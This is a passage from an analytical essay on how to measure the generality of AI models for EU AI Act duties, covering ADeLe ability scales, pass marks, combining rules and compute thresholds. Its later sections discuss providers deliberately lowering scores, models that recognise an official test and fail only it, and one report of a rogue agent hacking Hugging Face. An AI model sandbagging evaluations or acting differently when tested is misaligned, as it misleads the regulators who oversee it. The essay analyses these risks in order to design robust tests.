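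Ecologists usually want to compare the shapes of performance curves, so dividing each curve by its maximum makes sense. A small species may be slower than a large one at every temperature, and the division removes that difference. But it also makes an animal that performs uniformly badly look like a generalist. Levins' index has the same fault when an examiner applies it to test scores.

Applying the method to AI is an extrapolation, and it fails in the same way. If the pass mark is 80 percent of a model's own best score, the invented weak generalist, which scores 0.30 on all ten of its tasks, has a coverage of 100 percent, while the strong all-rounder has only 80 percent. Improving a model can also make it look narrower. A model that scores 0.70 on all ten tasks passes them all, but if its developer raises one score to 0.90, the mark rises to 0.72 and the model fails the other nine. An own-best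 mark can help a user find a model's relative weak spots, but it doesn't show whether the model is competent.

### Fixed scores and human comparisons

A fixed score is the simplest mark to apply, and it works when the score has a practical meaning, such as the share of invoices that a program processes without an error. It works badly across benchmarks of unequal difficulty. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) reports how a small open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, scored on four benchmarks that are all presented as tests of reasoning. It scored 90.5 percent on GSM8K, 61.8 percent on OlymMATH Easy, 59.1 percent on GPQA and 13.3 percent on OlymMATH Hard. With a pass mark of 60 percent, an examiner would conclude from GSM8K that the model is competent at reasoning and from GPQA that it isn't. But GPQA demands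 less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy and more scientific knowledge.

A single pass mark also doesn't account for guessing, which scores higher on some benchmarks than on others. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) points out that random answers might score 45 percent on one benchmark and 33 percent on another. A pass mark of 60 percent would then be 15 points above chance on the first and 27 points above chance on the second.

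Comparing models with people gives the scores a shared reference point, but an average human score isn't enough. Burden and colleagues imagine one benchmark on which everybody scores 50 percent and another on which people's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. A model that reaches three quarters of the human average scores 37.5 percent on both. That is worse than every person on the first benchmark but better than more than a third of people on the second.

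The result also depends on which people take the test. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) objects that many human baselines come from whoever was easy to recruit, such as graduate students or online workers. Specialists average about 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, and a baseline from the general public would be far lower. For a legal test of competence, the natural comparison is with people who ordinarily do the task. Most people can't translate Hungarian, so a system could beat the average person at it and still translate badly.

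### How ADeLe turns answers into ability levels

ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", is a method for putting different tests on shared scales. Zhou and colleagues rate the demands of each test item on 18 of these scales. Eleven cover general capabilities, such as verbal comprehension and logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge, such as natural science. The other two cover atypicality (how unfamiliar the item is) and volume (how much work it involves). A nineteenth scale records how hard the answer is to guess, since multiple-choice questions are easier to get right by luck.

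Each of the 18 scales runs from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (very high), with a written description and three example items for each level. In one well-known puzzle, Anne moves a marble while Sally is away, and the solver has to say where Sally will look for it. This puzzle may be level 4 on the scale for understanding other minds but level 0 on the scale for quantitative reasoning. On most of the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, an undergraduate degree and graduate study.

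The language model GPT-4o applied these descriptions to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. To check its ratings, five of the researchers rated 900 item-and-scale pairs by hand and settled their larger disagreements in a meeting. Their agreement with GPT-4o averaged 0.86, on an index where values above 0.7 count as good. Other scales may be harder to apply. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) used GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash as raters on a different list of capabilities and dropped two scales, one for prospective memory and one for attention and inhibitory control, because the raters didn't reliably agree.

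To measure a model's logical reasoning, the examiner groups items by their level on the logical reasoning scale and keeps only those that are no more demanding on any other scale. This makes a failure less likely to come from, say, missing knowledge of chemistry. The examiner then fits a falling S-shaped curve to the share of these items the model solves at each level. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50 percent. According to their paper's supplement, Zhou and colleagues calculate ability as the area under the curve, which is almost the same number if the model solves nearly everything at level 0. This is the quantity that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues called capability in 2021, with one curve for each scale.

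An ability score doesn't depend on how many easy and hard items the test contains. Llama-3.1-405B, a large open model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science and solves 62 percent of the items used to measure that ability. If the examiner added 500 copies of each level 5 item, the model's average would fall below 40 percent, but its ability would still be 4.3. The score also doesn't change when other companies release new models, as it would if the examiner had estimated difficulty from a population of models.

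### What an ability score leaves out

An ability of 4 means that a model solves half the items at level 4, which is a low standard for competence. Few people would call a translator competent who got every second letter wrong. How far below level 4 the model becomes reliable depends on the steepness of its curve. If the chance of success at level h is

P(h) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(h − a)))

where a is the ability and k the steepness, then success reaches 90 percent at level a − 2.2/k. For two models with an ability of 4, one with a k of 2 and the other with a k of 1, these levels are 2.9 and 1.8. Zhou and colleagues found that the curves for attention are steep and those for knowledge of social science are much flatter, so equal abilities in the two areas don't imply equal reliability. A regulator that wanted a stricter standard could read the same curves at 80 or 90 percent.

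The method can also underrate a specialist's strengths. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a post from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, gives the example of a model with an ability of 6 in formal sciences, such as mathematics, and 1 in natural science. If an item requires level 4 in formal sciences and level 3 in natural science, the model will probably fail because it lacks the natural science. But because the item's highest demand is in formal sciences, the failure lowers the model's score there rather than in natural science. Uneven models may therefore look more even than they are, which is a particular drawback in a test of generality.

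The best evidence for the scales is that they predict results on new items. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict from an item's demands whether a given language model would solve it. They measured how often it gave a higher chance of success to an item the language model solved than to one it failed. It did so about 84 percent of the time on tasks like those in its training data, 81 percent on unfamiliar tasks, and 75 percent on whole benchmarks it had never seen, where guessing would give 50 percent. Demand levels clearly help predict results on new tasks, though the statistical model still gets a quarter of the comparisons between items from new benchmarks wrong.

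### Four domains chosen from fourteen

Burden and colleagues used ADeLe to turn the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model into a test. They wanted it to be easy to apply, hard to manipulate and useful for about two years. The test covers the Act's requirements for generality and competence, but not integration into other products or the exemption for research models. They wrote their report as outside experts for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, and it doesn't represent the Commission's position. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* is a conference version of the same work.

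They started from a list of 14 cognitive abilities and selected four:

- attention and search, which means focusing on relevant information and finding items that meet given criteria
- comprehension and compositional expression, which means understanding and producing language or other representations of ideas
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, which means generalising from examples and learning from instructions
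- quantitative and logical reasoning.

The ten they left out are memory, sensorimotor interaction, vision, hearing, planning, communication, emotion and self-control, navigation, understanding other minds, and metacognition (judging one's own knowledge). They consider the four a minimum for a general-purpose model but accept that others could defend a different choice. Requiring all 14 would exclude models that can do a great deal but cannot, for example, control a body.

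The examiner first decides which model and which tools to test, then excludes any model that can't take instructions for flexible tasks. A model that works in several media, such as text and speech, needs to show competence in only one of them. The examiner measures the model's ability in each domain and combines the results into a verdict.

Excluding models that can't take instructions would remove many narrow models, such as chess engines and simple speech transcribers, before any ability test began. Models that follow instructions but are good at only a few kinds of work, such as a model for legal drafting, are harder to classify. The four domains may not identify these models as narrow, because they include none of ADeLe's five areas of knowledge. A model could understand, search and reason well about contracts while knowing almost no medicine.

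The domains also overlap. In ADeLe's items, the demand for conceptualisation correlates with the demand for logical reasoning at above 0.8, so high scores in both are weaker evidence of breadth than high scores in two unrelated areas. The four domains are also not the best predictors of success. Zhou and colleagues found that six of their 19 measures predict success nearly as well as all 19, and only two of those six, conceptualisation and logical reasoning, are among the four domains. The remaining four measures are knowing the limits of one's knowledge, identifying relevant information, knowledge of formal sciences, and how hard an answer is to guess.

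The result of a legal test that counts the domains a model passes depends directly on which domains are in the list. The ADeLe Team argues that the initial choice of categories matters little, provided that researchers then use test results to find the ones that predict a model's performance. That is reasonable if the goal is prediction rather than a count of domains passed.

### Rules for combining the domains

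Burden and colleagues say a regulator could either average the domain scores and set a cut-off for the average, or set a pass mark for each domain and count the passes. For averaging, the arithmetic mean lets a strong domain make up for a weak one, while the geometric and harmonic means penalise weak domains more. For counting passes, Burden and colleagues give two as an example of a sufficient number and later suggest three out of four. Requiring all four would exclude otherwise broad models that fail in only one domain.

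The method of combining results across domains makes a large difference for an uneven model. Suppose a model has an ability of 5 in three domains and 1 in the fourth. Its arithmetic mean is 4.0, its geometric mean 3.3 and its harmonic mean 2.5. With a pass mark of 4 in each domain, it passes in three of the four domains.

Counting passes is the better rule for measuring generality, for the same reasons that task coverage is better than an average. With equal weights, passing three of four domains gives 75 percent coverage. But with only four domains, one result near the pass mark can move coverage by 25 percentage points. In their charts for this rule, Burden and colleagues count six scores because they split comprehension from expression and logical from quantitative reasoning. Language and reasoning therefore each make up a third of the total instead of a quarter.

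### The cost of a human scale

Burden and colleagues recommend relating each demand level to the share of people who can solve items at that level. A pass mark would then have a plain meaning, such as "as good as one person in a hundred". For the lower levels, they estimate that a few hundred items per domain, with dozens of answers per item, would be enough, and that an examiner could recruit the participants online.

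The difficulty of the hardest items is hard to measure because so few people can solve them. If one person in 1,000 can solve an item, there is a 90 percent chance that nobody in a sample of 100 will solve it. Confirming that only one person in 100,000 can solve an item would take around 100,000 people, and even then there would be a 37 percent chance that none of them succeeded. Burden and colleagues suggest testing people on moderately difficult items and extrapolating to harder ones, using language models to select the few hardest items for experts, or recruiting people who are likely to do well. These methods are practical, but they rely on assumptions instead of measurement at the levels where the pass mark might lie.

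The meaning of the levels is also unsettled. Zhou and colleagues intended level l to be roughly what one person in 10^(l − 1) can solve, so one in 1,000 at level 4. Burden and colleagues describe it as one in 10^l, so one in 10,000 at level 4. The formal definition in the 2026 paper supports Zhou and colleagues' version. It places an item at level l if at least 95 percent of random groups of 10^l people would include someone who solves it. The paper takes the highest such l, but it must mean the lowest, because a larger group is always more likely to include a success. Level 3 then covers items that between one person in 334 and one in 34 can solve, a range centred on one in 100.

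Romero and colleagues tried to set the levels from existing data. They took results from international school tests and other studies, described the people who had taken each test to a language model, and asked it to estimate how the whole world's population would do. If p is the estimated share of people who would succeed, an item's level is

L = −log_B(p)

where B is how many times rarer success becomes with each level. They estimate B separately for each scale. If it were 10 for one scale and 3 for another, level 4 would mean one person in 10,000 on the first and one in 81 on the second, so a pass mark of 4 would be far stricter in one domain. They report low errors for the best version of their method where they could check it against real groups. After putting the scales on a common footing, they found that current models are further ahead of people in knowledge than in other abilities.

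*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* uses some of the same data but judges extrapolation to the world's population too fragile for now. It builds a narrower standard from 183 questions for pupils aged 13 to 14. The post defines an imaginary pupil who solves every question that at least a given share of real pupils got right and fails the rest. It then calculates this pupil's abilities the same way as a model's. By mid-2024, language models had overtaken a pupil at roughly the top 20 percent on every scale where the comparison was possible. A standard like this is easy to produce and understand, but few people would accept a good eighth-grader's performance as the standard for competent legal or medical work.

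### The test on fifteen models

Burden and colleagues tried their rules on 15 language models, using ADeLe scores that had not yet been adjusted to a human scale. The table gives the average ability of the nine highest-scoring models. The DeepSeek models are small models trained to imitate a larger one, and the number after each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
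|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | 5.19 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 | 4.40 |
| DeepSeek distilled, 32 | 4.40 | 4.34 |
| DeepSeek distilled, 14 | 4.13 | 4.09 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.84 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 | 3.73 | 3.70 |
| DeepSeek distilled, 7 | 3.68 | 3.64 |
| Llama 3.2, 90 | 3.63 | 3.58 |
| DeepSeek distilled, 1.5 | 2.85 | 2.81 |

The other six models average between 0.57 and 2.63. By the arithmetic mean, eight models qualify as general-purpose at a cut-off of 3.5, four at 4.0 and one at 4.5. The same models qualify at each cut-off under the geometric and harmonic means, and the choice of mean changes no score by more than 0.14.

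Burden and colleagues conclude that the cut-off matters much more than the type of average and that the arithmetic mean may be good enough. That holds for these 15 models because their abilities are balanced. All are general language models, and none resembles the uneven model whose average ranged from 2.5 to 4.0. The test therefore shows that the framework can sort language models by capability, but not that it can tell a broad system from a narrow one.

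Burden and colleagues say that at a cut-off of 4.0, the models people intuitively see as general-purpose qualify, and they give GPT-4o as an example. But GPT-4o scores 3.90 in their table, and it falls below 4.0 whichever of the three means is used. A distilled model with 14 billion parameters does qualify, so the cut-off doesn't match intuition as well as they suggest. A cut-off of 3.75 would have included GPT-4o and still excluded both large Llama models.

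The cut-offs they tested are also hard to reconcile with the Act's recitals. Under recital 98, a model with a billion parameters and enough training data should count as general. The smallest Llama model has about a billion parameters and averages 1.61. A cut-off low enough to include it would admit 13 of the 15 models, whereas even a cut-off of 3.0 admits only eight. GPT-3.5-Turbo, which OpenAI used in ChatGPT, averages 2.30 and would also miss a cut-off of 3.0. Burden and colleagues say they chose their range to limit how many models would qualify, and leave the final figure to the authorities.

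Their comparison of ability with training compute contains a larger error. They estimate compute with the same formula as the Commission, six times the parameters times the tokens, but the axis of their chart ends near 10^22 FLOP. Meta reported training the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion tokens, which gives at least 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, over 3,000 times the end of the axis. The ability scores don't depend on these estimates, but the chart can't be used to show how ability grows with compute or to check the Commission's criterion of 10^23 FLOP.

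The corrected figure also shows that a competence cut-off of 4.0 would conflict with the Act. The largest Llama model, one of the largest open models of its time, was trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the level at which the Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk. But its average of 3.73 is below the cut-off, so it wouldn't count as general-purpose, and neither the duties for general-purpose models nor those for systemic risk would apply to it.

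### When most models pass

A fixed pass mark separates systems only while some of them fail. Twenty models form 190 pairs. If ten models pass a task, the task distinguishes the two models in 100 of these pairs. If 19 pass, it distinguishes them in only 19 pairs, and if all 20 pass, in none. Researchers call this saturation. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that a benchmark's ability to distinguish competing systems therefore depends disproportionately on items near the limit of what the best systems can do.

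Saturation is a serious fault in a test if the regulator wants to rank the strongest models, but it may be the correct result if the regulator wants to know whether a model is general. If every new language model can competently do a wide range of tasks, every one meets the definition of generality.

Burden and colleagues recommend adjusting the cut-off periodically in light of new models and policy aims. But if it rose to keep pace with the best models, a model could lose its general-purpose status without changing. That status would again depend on the model's competitors, which ADeLe's fixed scales are supposed to prevent. A regulator can instead keep the standard for generality fixed and use a separate measure of capability to identify the strongest models. The cut-off can still be corrected for leaked questions or faulty items, since this keeps the standard the same.

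ADeLe's current items limit how well it can measure very capable models, although Zhou and colleagues present it as a remedy for saturation because an ability has no upper limit. The set has very few items at the top level and no finer levels above 5. To fit each curve, the researchers also assume that success falls to zero at an imaginary level 20, and they give that assumption as much weight as all the real results together. If a model solved everything at levels 1 to 5, a steep curve that dropped anywhere between levels 6 and 19 would fit about equally well, so the data would hardly constrain the estimate of its ability. The average of 5.33 for o1 is already an extrapolation beyond the rated levels.

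Newer scores go further into this region. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* covers 21 models and finds that at least one has exceeded level 5 on every scale. On the scale for volume, level 5 means work that would take a competent person at least 16 hours. The results leave out Anthropic's Claude models and cover only text, without tools, so they probably understate what the best systems could do. They also can't show how far above level 5 the leading models are, or whether one is much broader than another above that level. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that AI has advanced quickly since it developed this version in early 2025, and has asked others to help define newer ones.

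These gaps at the top do not much affect the legal definition if the pass mark is 3 or 4, because the items cover those levels and a model that does well at level 5 is safely above the mark. The uncertainty would become a problem if a regulator raised the mark to 5 or higher to keep the test selective.

### Reporting coverage at every pass mark

An examiner can use the same scores to report task coverage at every possible pass mark instead of choosing one. Plotting coverage against the pass mark gives a curve that starts at 100 percent and never rises as the mark increases. Ecologists can similarly report an animal's thermal breadth at several percentages of its maximum performance. An AI coverage curve should use fixed marks, however, because marks set relative to a system's own best score would reward uniformly poor performance. The table shows coverage at four marks for the invented systems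 used earlier to compare breadth indices.

| Pass mark | Savant | Weak generalist | Half-specialist | Strong all-rounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 40% | 10% | 0% | 50% | 80% |
| 60% | 10% | 0% | 50% | 80% |
| 80% | 10% | 0% | 50% | 80% |

The weak generalist's coverage falls to zero once the mark passes 30 percent. The strong all-rounder's coverage stays at 80 percent for any mark from just above 30 percent to 95 percent, so choosing 60 or 70 makes no difference to its result. If one system's curve is never below another's, the first system is at least as broad at every mark. But when the curves cross, as those of the weak generalist and the half-specialist do, which system is broader depends on the mark.

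The area under the curve equals the system's average score. Each task adds its weight to the curve at every mark up to the score the system got on it, so

∫ C(t) dt = Σ w x

where C(t) is coverage at pass mark t, w is a task's weight and x is the system's score on it, from 0 to 1. The curve therefore contains both the average and the coverage at any chosen mark. A regulator shouldn't use the area as its test of generality, though, because that would bring back the average, with all its faults.

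The curve's horizontal axis should use a common scale, such as ADeLe's levels, because percentages from different benchmarks are not comparable, whether on a curve or in a single pass mark. Suppose a model has abilities of 4.6, 4.2, 3.9 and 3.1 in the Joint Research Centre's four domains. Its coverage is 100 percent at marks up to 3.1, 75 percent up to 3.9, 50 percent up to 4.2 and 25 percent up to 4.6. If the law required three passes out of four, the model would qualify at a mark of 3.9 but not at 4.0. The curve shows how close the case is, which a single verdict would hide. Four domains are too few for a smooth curve, so a larger battery would be more informative.

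The number of attempts per task limits how much detail a curve can show. With ten attempts, scores come in steps of 10 percentage points, so a small drop between marks of 60 and 65 percent isn't meaningful. The curve also doesn't show which tasks a model fails, and two models with identical curves may have opposite strengths, so the examiner would still need to publish the capability profile.

A legal threshold requires a yes-or-no verdict, so someone must choose a point on the curve. A regulator could set a main pass mark of 60 percent, for example, and check whether the verdict changes anywhere between 50 and 70. With a coverage cut-off of 60 percent, the strong all-rounder would qualify at every pass mark in that range, and the other three systems would fail at all of them. Only models whose verdict changed would need closer examination.

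## Turning a measure of generality into a legal trigger

If classifying an AI system as general brings legal duties, its provider has a reason to want a low score. Providers normally want high scores, because they publish benchmark results to advertise their models. A regulator has to decide whether generality is a sensible basis for legal duties, and whether a measure of it would still work if providers wanted their models to score low.

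### Why duties might attach to the model

The argument for a generality trigger is that people can use a general system in ways nobody could have listed in advance, so rules written for particular uses will miss some of them. Some duties should therefore apply to the model itself, whatever people do with it, and generality identifies the models that need them.

Developers of general-purpose AI often can't foresee what others will do with it. Even Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), who reject general-purpose AI as a regulatory target in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, agree on this point. The developer of a hiring tool, by contrast, knows what the tool is for and often works with the customer.

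It is less clear that rules for particular uses miss much. A law against discrimination in hiring covers a chatbot that ranks job applicants, even if its developer never imagined that use. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend regulating uses and their consequences, as much of the AI Act already does. According to the European Commission, the Act bans nine practices, including social scoring, and sets stricter rules for high-risk uses, such as scoring exams and sorting CVs.

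The newest of the nine bans covers systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. Legislators added it in 2026, once the harm was obvious, and it takes effect in December. A delay like that would be unacceptable for an engineered pandemic. Rules for uses also depend on users following them, which someone building a weapon won't do. Some harms also occur without a user. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that a rogue OpenAI agent hacked the AI platform Hugging Face days before the EU's enforcement powers began.

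Wang and colleagues object mainly to the last step, which places duties on the model because of its unlisted uses. A model raises different problems in each use, such as unsuitable content in children's stories, invented facts in contracts and insecure code in software. These uses share only technical features, such as the model's size and training compute. Rules aimed at the model therefore tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

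A direct measure of generality would answer part of this objection, because it describes what a model can do rather than how its developer built it. It still wouldn't show which use will cause harm. That matters less for duties that are useful whatever the application, such as documentation, which a company needs whether it is building a medical or a legal product on someone else's model. The copyright duties fit this argument less well. A music generator trained on songs raises much the same copyright questions as a language model trained on books, but the Commission treats the music generator as out of scope.

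Wang and colleagues accept rules based on technical properties under three conditions: regulating uses must be demonstrably impractical; the risk must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the rule's benefits must outweigh its harms. A generality trigger meets these conditions best for catastrophic misuse and worst for everyday harms that existing laws cover. Even for catastrophes, Wang and colleagues recommend looking at every step that leads to the harm. Building a biological weapon takes materials, equipment and laboratory skill as well as information, so screening orders for biological materials could stop an attacker whichever model gave the advice. But AI might find a route that uses materials nobody controls, so screening can't entirely replace duties on models.

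### Dangerous systems that are not general

A biological design tool proposes new proteins or DNA sequences with chosen properties. ESM3, a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale, took about 10^24 FLOP to train, but it generates proteins, not language, images or video. It would rate as narrow on a good test of generality, and so would a tool that could only make viruses more transmissible. None of the duties the AI Act places on general-purpose models, including those for systemic risk, would then apply to that tool.

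Wang and colleagues distinguish two ways a general-purpose model could contribute to a pandemic. It could help people without expertise make a biological weapon, or it could discover pathogens more lethal than any known. Breadth matters most for the first, because a novice needs help with many steps, whereas an expert who wants a more lethal pathogen might need only a specialised tool. A legal trigger based on generality is therefore much better suited to the first threat than to the second.

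The United States briefly had a separate threshold for specialised biological models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The lower threshold covered potentially dangerous specialised models without requiring them to be classified as general. The EU would need a similar threshold to cover such models.

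### Training compute compared with direct tests

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, and presumes that a model has them if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A model with 100 billion parameters reaches that threshold when trained on about 17 trillion tokens. The threshold is a proxy for capability and applies only to models that are already general-purpose. The Commission also uses compute as a proxy for generality, with a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, so the comparison between compute and direct testing matters for both capability and generality.

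| | Training compute | Direct test of generality |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low, since developers need to track it anyway | Test runs, staff time and a supply of unleaked tasks |
| Timing | Can be estimated before training starts | Needs a model to test |
| Main source of error | Ignores data quality and better algorithms | Choice of tasks, pass mark and sampling |
| Main way to evade it | Reach the same ability with less counted compute | Perform badly on purpose |

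The strongest argument for a compute threshold is that it gives regulators early notice. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10^25 threshold or learning that its model will cross it, which can be before training ends. Early notice is valuable if the danger is theft or an accident during internal testing. An examiner could test unfinished versions of a model, but a low score halfway through training is weak evidence of how the final model will perform.

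Wang and colleagues warn that a compute threshold can include harmless climate models and miss misinformation bots that need little compute. Including harmless models is less of a problem in the EU, where the threshold applies only to general-purpose models and so excludes climate models. Missing harmful ones becomes more of a problem as developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute.

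*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a 2025 industry submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, calls capability evaluations "the best metric" for generality and capability, but says benchmarks are too unstable and unstandardised to give companies legal certainty on their own. It considers compute an imperfect substitute that is more practical for now and better than measuring the amount of training data or money spent. But compute is also uncertain, because there is no standard way to count it. The submission objects, for example, to counting the compute used to generate synthetic training data, since much of that data may never be used to train the final model.

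The submission also proposes capability tests as an optional alternative to compute. Letting providers choose the method would make wrongful exemptions more likely. Suppose each method wrongly exempts 10 percent of the models that should be covered, independently of the other. Then 19 percent of those models would be exempt if a provider needed an exemption from only one method, compared with 1 percent if it needed both, though requiring both would also cover more models that should be exempt.

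Either trigger can change what developers build. Wang and colleagues compare technical thresholds to the EU's rules on genetically modified crops, which targeted a particular method of altering DNA. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations, which may be at least as risky. The industry submission describes a similar incentive in the Commission's draft guidelines, which counted the compute used to modify a model together with the compute used to train the original. A company that trained a model with 9.99 × 10^24 FLOP and used another 2 × 10^22 to make it safer would reach a total just over 10^25, so it could avoid the extra duties by skipping the safety work.

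### A test score for high-impact capabilities

The framework used to test fifteen models in four domains comes from a series of six studies by outside experts for the Joint Research Centre. Another study in the series, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), describes how a regulator could identify the most advanced models from benchmark scores. Its method measures capability rather than generality, but it shows what a legal trigger based on tests would involve.

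The regulator first collects the scores of many models on several benchmarks. It puts the benchmarks on a common scale and applies principal component analysis, the method Epoch AI used to find a dominant dimension in benchmark data. The first component supplies the weights for a single score. In an example with 33 models, these were the weights:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
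| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 2.60 |
| GPQA-diamond | Difficult science questions | 3.27 |
| MATH-level-5 | Hard mathematics | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | Short programs | 1.98 |

To score a model, the regulator expresses each of its four results as a proportion, multiplies each by its weight, adds the products and subtracts 5.25. The regulator then picks a reference model and uses its score as the cut-off. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o as an illustration, which gave a cut-off of 0.993.

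The first component accounted for 69 percent of the variation between models. Once the scores were on a common scale, the four benchmarks had almost equal weights, so Hobbhahn and colleagues also offer a simpler version based on an ordinary weighted average. To limit costs, they suggest avoiding benchmarks that cost more than $1,000 to run or take a skilled employee more than three days. A model would first take MMLU-Pro, and a score below 65 percent would exempt it from the rest. Models that passed would take the science and mathematics tests, and only those that also did well on these would take the more expensive ones.

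Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks and cut-off every six months. A rising cut-off makes sense for high-impact capabilities because the Act defines them by comparison with the most advanced models, but it doesn't make sense for a test of generality.

The low-cost first test creates a loophole. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest score in the example, 3.11, and got 79 percent on MMLU-Pro. If its MMLU-Pro result fell to 64 percent and nothing else changed, its overall score would be 2.71, still the second highest of the 33, but the first test would exempt it. A model could also be exempted by accident. DeepSeek-R1 ranked 31st because it kept running out of tokens before it gave an answer, and in a real assessment its 50 percent on MMLU-Pro would have exempted it. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that their setup for that model was broken and present the table only as an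 illustration.

### Strict combining rules are easier to escape

The rule for combining results across domains can make gaming much easier. Suppose a model has an ability of 4.5 in each of the framework's four domains, and its provider lowers one of them to 1.0. The arithmetic mean falls to 3.6, while the harmonic mean falls to 2.4. The table assumes that a duty begins at 3.5, so the provider would avoid the duty only under the harmonic mean.

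| Rule | Result with one ability at 1.0 | Smallest change that escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of at least 3.5 | 3.6, covered | One ability below 0.5 |
| Geometric mean of at least 3.5 | 3.1, exempt | One ability below 1.6 |
| Harmonic mean of at least 3.5 | 2.4, exempt | One ability below 2.1 |
| At least 3.5 in all four domains | Exempt | One ability below 3.5 |
| At least 3.5 in any three domains | Covered | Two abilities below 3.5 |

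A model has to do well at everything to get a high harmonic mean. That suits a prize, but when a high score brings legal duties, it lets a provider avoid them by spoiling a single result. Requiring a pass in every domain is the easiest of these rules to escape. Requiring passes in three of four domains is harder, because a provider whose model would pass all four has to spoil two. Task coverage over a large battery is harder still. A model that passes 90 of 100 equally weighted tasks would need to fail another 31 to fall below a cut-off of 60 percent.

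Providers could lower a model's score by training it to answer test questions badly, or by testing it with poor prompts and tools. Hobbhahn and colleagues think reputation will discourage this, because customers also read benchmark scores. They would ban training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score, and rely on statistical checks and whistleblowers to detect it. The regulator could also run the tests itself. If the regulator gets a substantially better result using the provider's stated methods, the regulator's result should count.

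Reputation is weaker protection if a model can recognise the official test and fail only that test. Hidden tasks would help, and so would comparing the official result with the provider's advertising and with what customers use the model for. A provider that sells a model for legal and financial work would find it hard to explain why the model failed every test in both fields.

No combining rule helps if the provider splits the system into several models. A company could put separate models for law, medicine and programming behind one chat window, with a small program that sends each request to the right one. Each model might be narrow even though the product is general. The Act's definition applies to models, so a regulator would need a rule for when to test several of them together.

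### Scores close to the cut-off

In the example by Hobbhahn and colleagues, Mistral Large scored 0.942, just below GPT-4o's 0.993. Three or four more correct answers out of the 198 questions in GPQA-diamond would have closed the gap. Hobbhahn and colleagues tested the method's robustness by adding random noise, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, to every benchmark result. The ranking hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.97, and they concluded that the method was robust enough for practical purposes.

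A stable ranking doesn't guarantee a stable legal status, which depends on a single comparison. With the weights in their formula, that much noise gives a model's overall score a standard deviation of

0.025 × √(2.60² + 3.27² + 2.30² + 1.98²) = 0.13

This is more than twice the gap between Mistral Large and the cut-off. If the cut-off stays fixed, noise alone would put Mistral Large above it in about 35 percent of tests.

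A regulator can allow for sampling error by setting a margin around the cut-off. Suppose a duty should apply from a task coverage of 60 percent, and the examiner tests 400 randomly chosen tasks. To miss no more than 5 percent of models whose true coverage is exactly 60 percent, the regulator would have to apply the duty from a measured 56 percent. To wrongly include no more than 5 percent of models just below the cut-off, it would have to apply the duty from 64 percent. The regulator could treat models above 64 percent as general and those below 56 percent as not general, and retest those in between. If it needed a single figure, the lower one would suit inexpensive duties, such as writing documentation, and the higher one would suit expensive duties if missing a model did little harm.

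Retesting needs a rule about which results count. A model with a true coverage of 62 percent has about a 20 percent chance of scoring below 60 percent in one test of 400 tasks. If its provider can take five tests with fresh tasks and submit the lowest score, the chance rises to about two in three. If the regulator pools all five tests instead, the chance falls to about 3 percent. The regulator should therefore require providers to register each official test before running it and to report every result.

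The law can also presume that a model is covered and leave the provider to prove otherwise. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the provider of a model above 10^25 FLOP can contest its classification by showing that the model's capabilities don't present systemic risk. A similar presumption could work for generality. The Commission could first sort models by compute and type of output, which is inexpensive, and require a full coverage test, which is more accurate, only when a provider disputes the result.

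Regulators should closely examine evidence against such a presumption, because a low score is easier to fake than a high one. A provider that wants an exemption should give the regulator access to the model and the full test records, not just the scores.

### When a modified model counts as new

A model's status can also change after release. In a third study in the series, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, ask how much a model's behaviour must change before the law should treat it as a new model. Their preferred method compares capability profiles in the same four domains and adds up the differences:

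d = Σ |original ability − modified ability|

The distance is the sum of the differences in the four abilities, so it is 1.2 whether all four rise by 0.3 or only one rises, by 1.2. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this sum to using only the largest difference, because successive changes in the same direction add up. The sum prevents gaming only if the regulator always compares the new version with the original. A provider that compared each version with the one before could make a large change in many small steps, each below the cut-off.

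They also consider comparing the two models' answers question by question, with a measure called CAPA:

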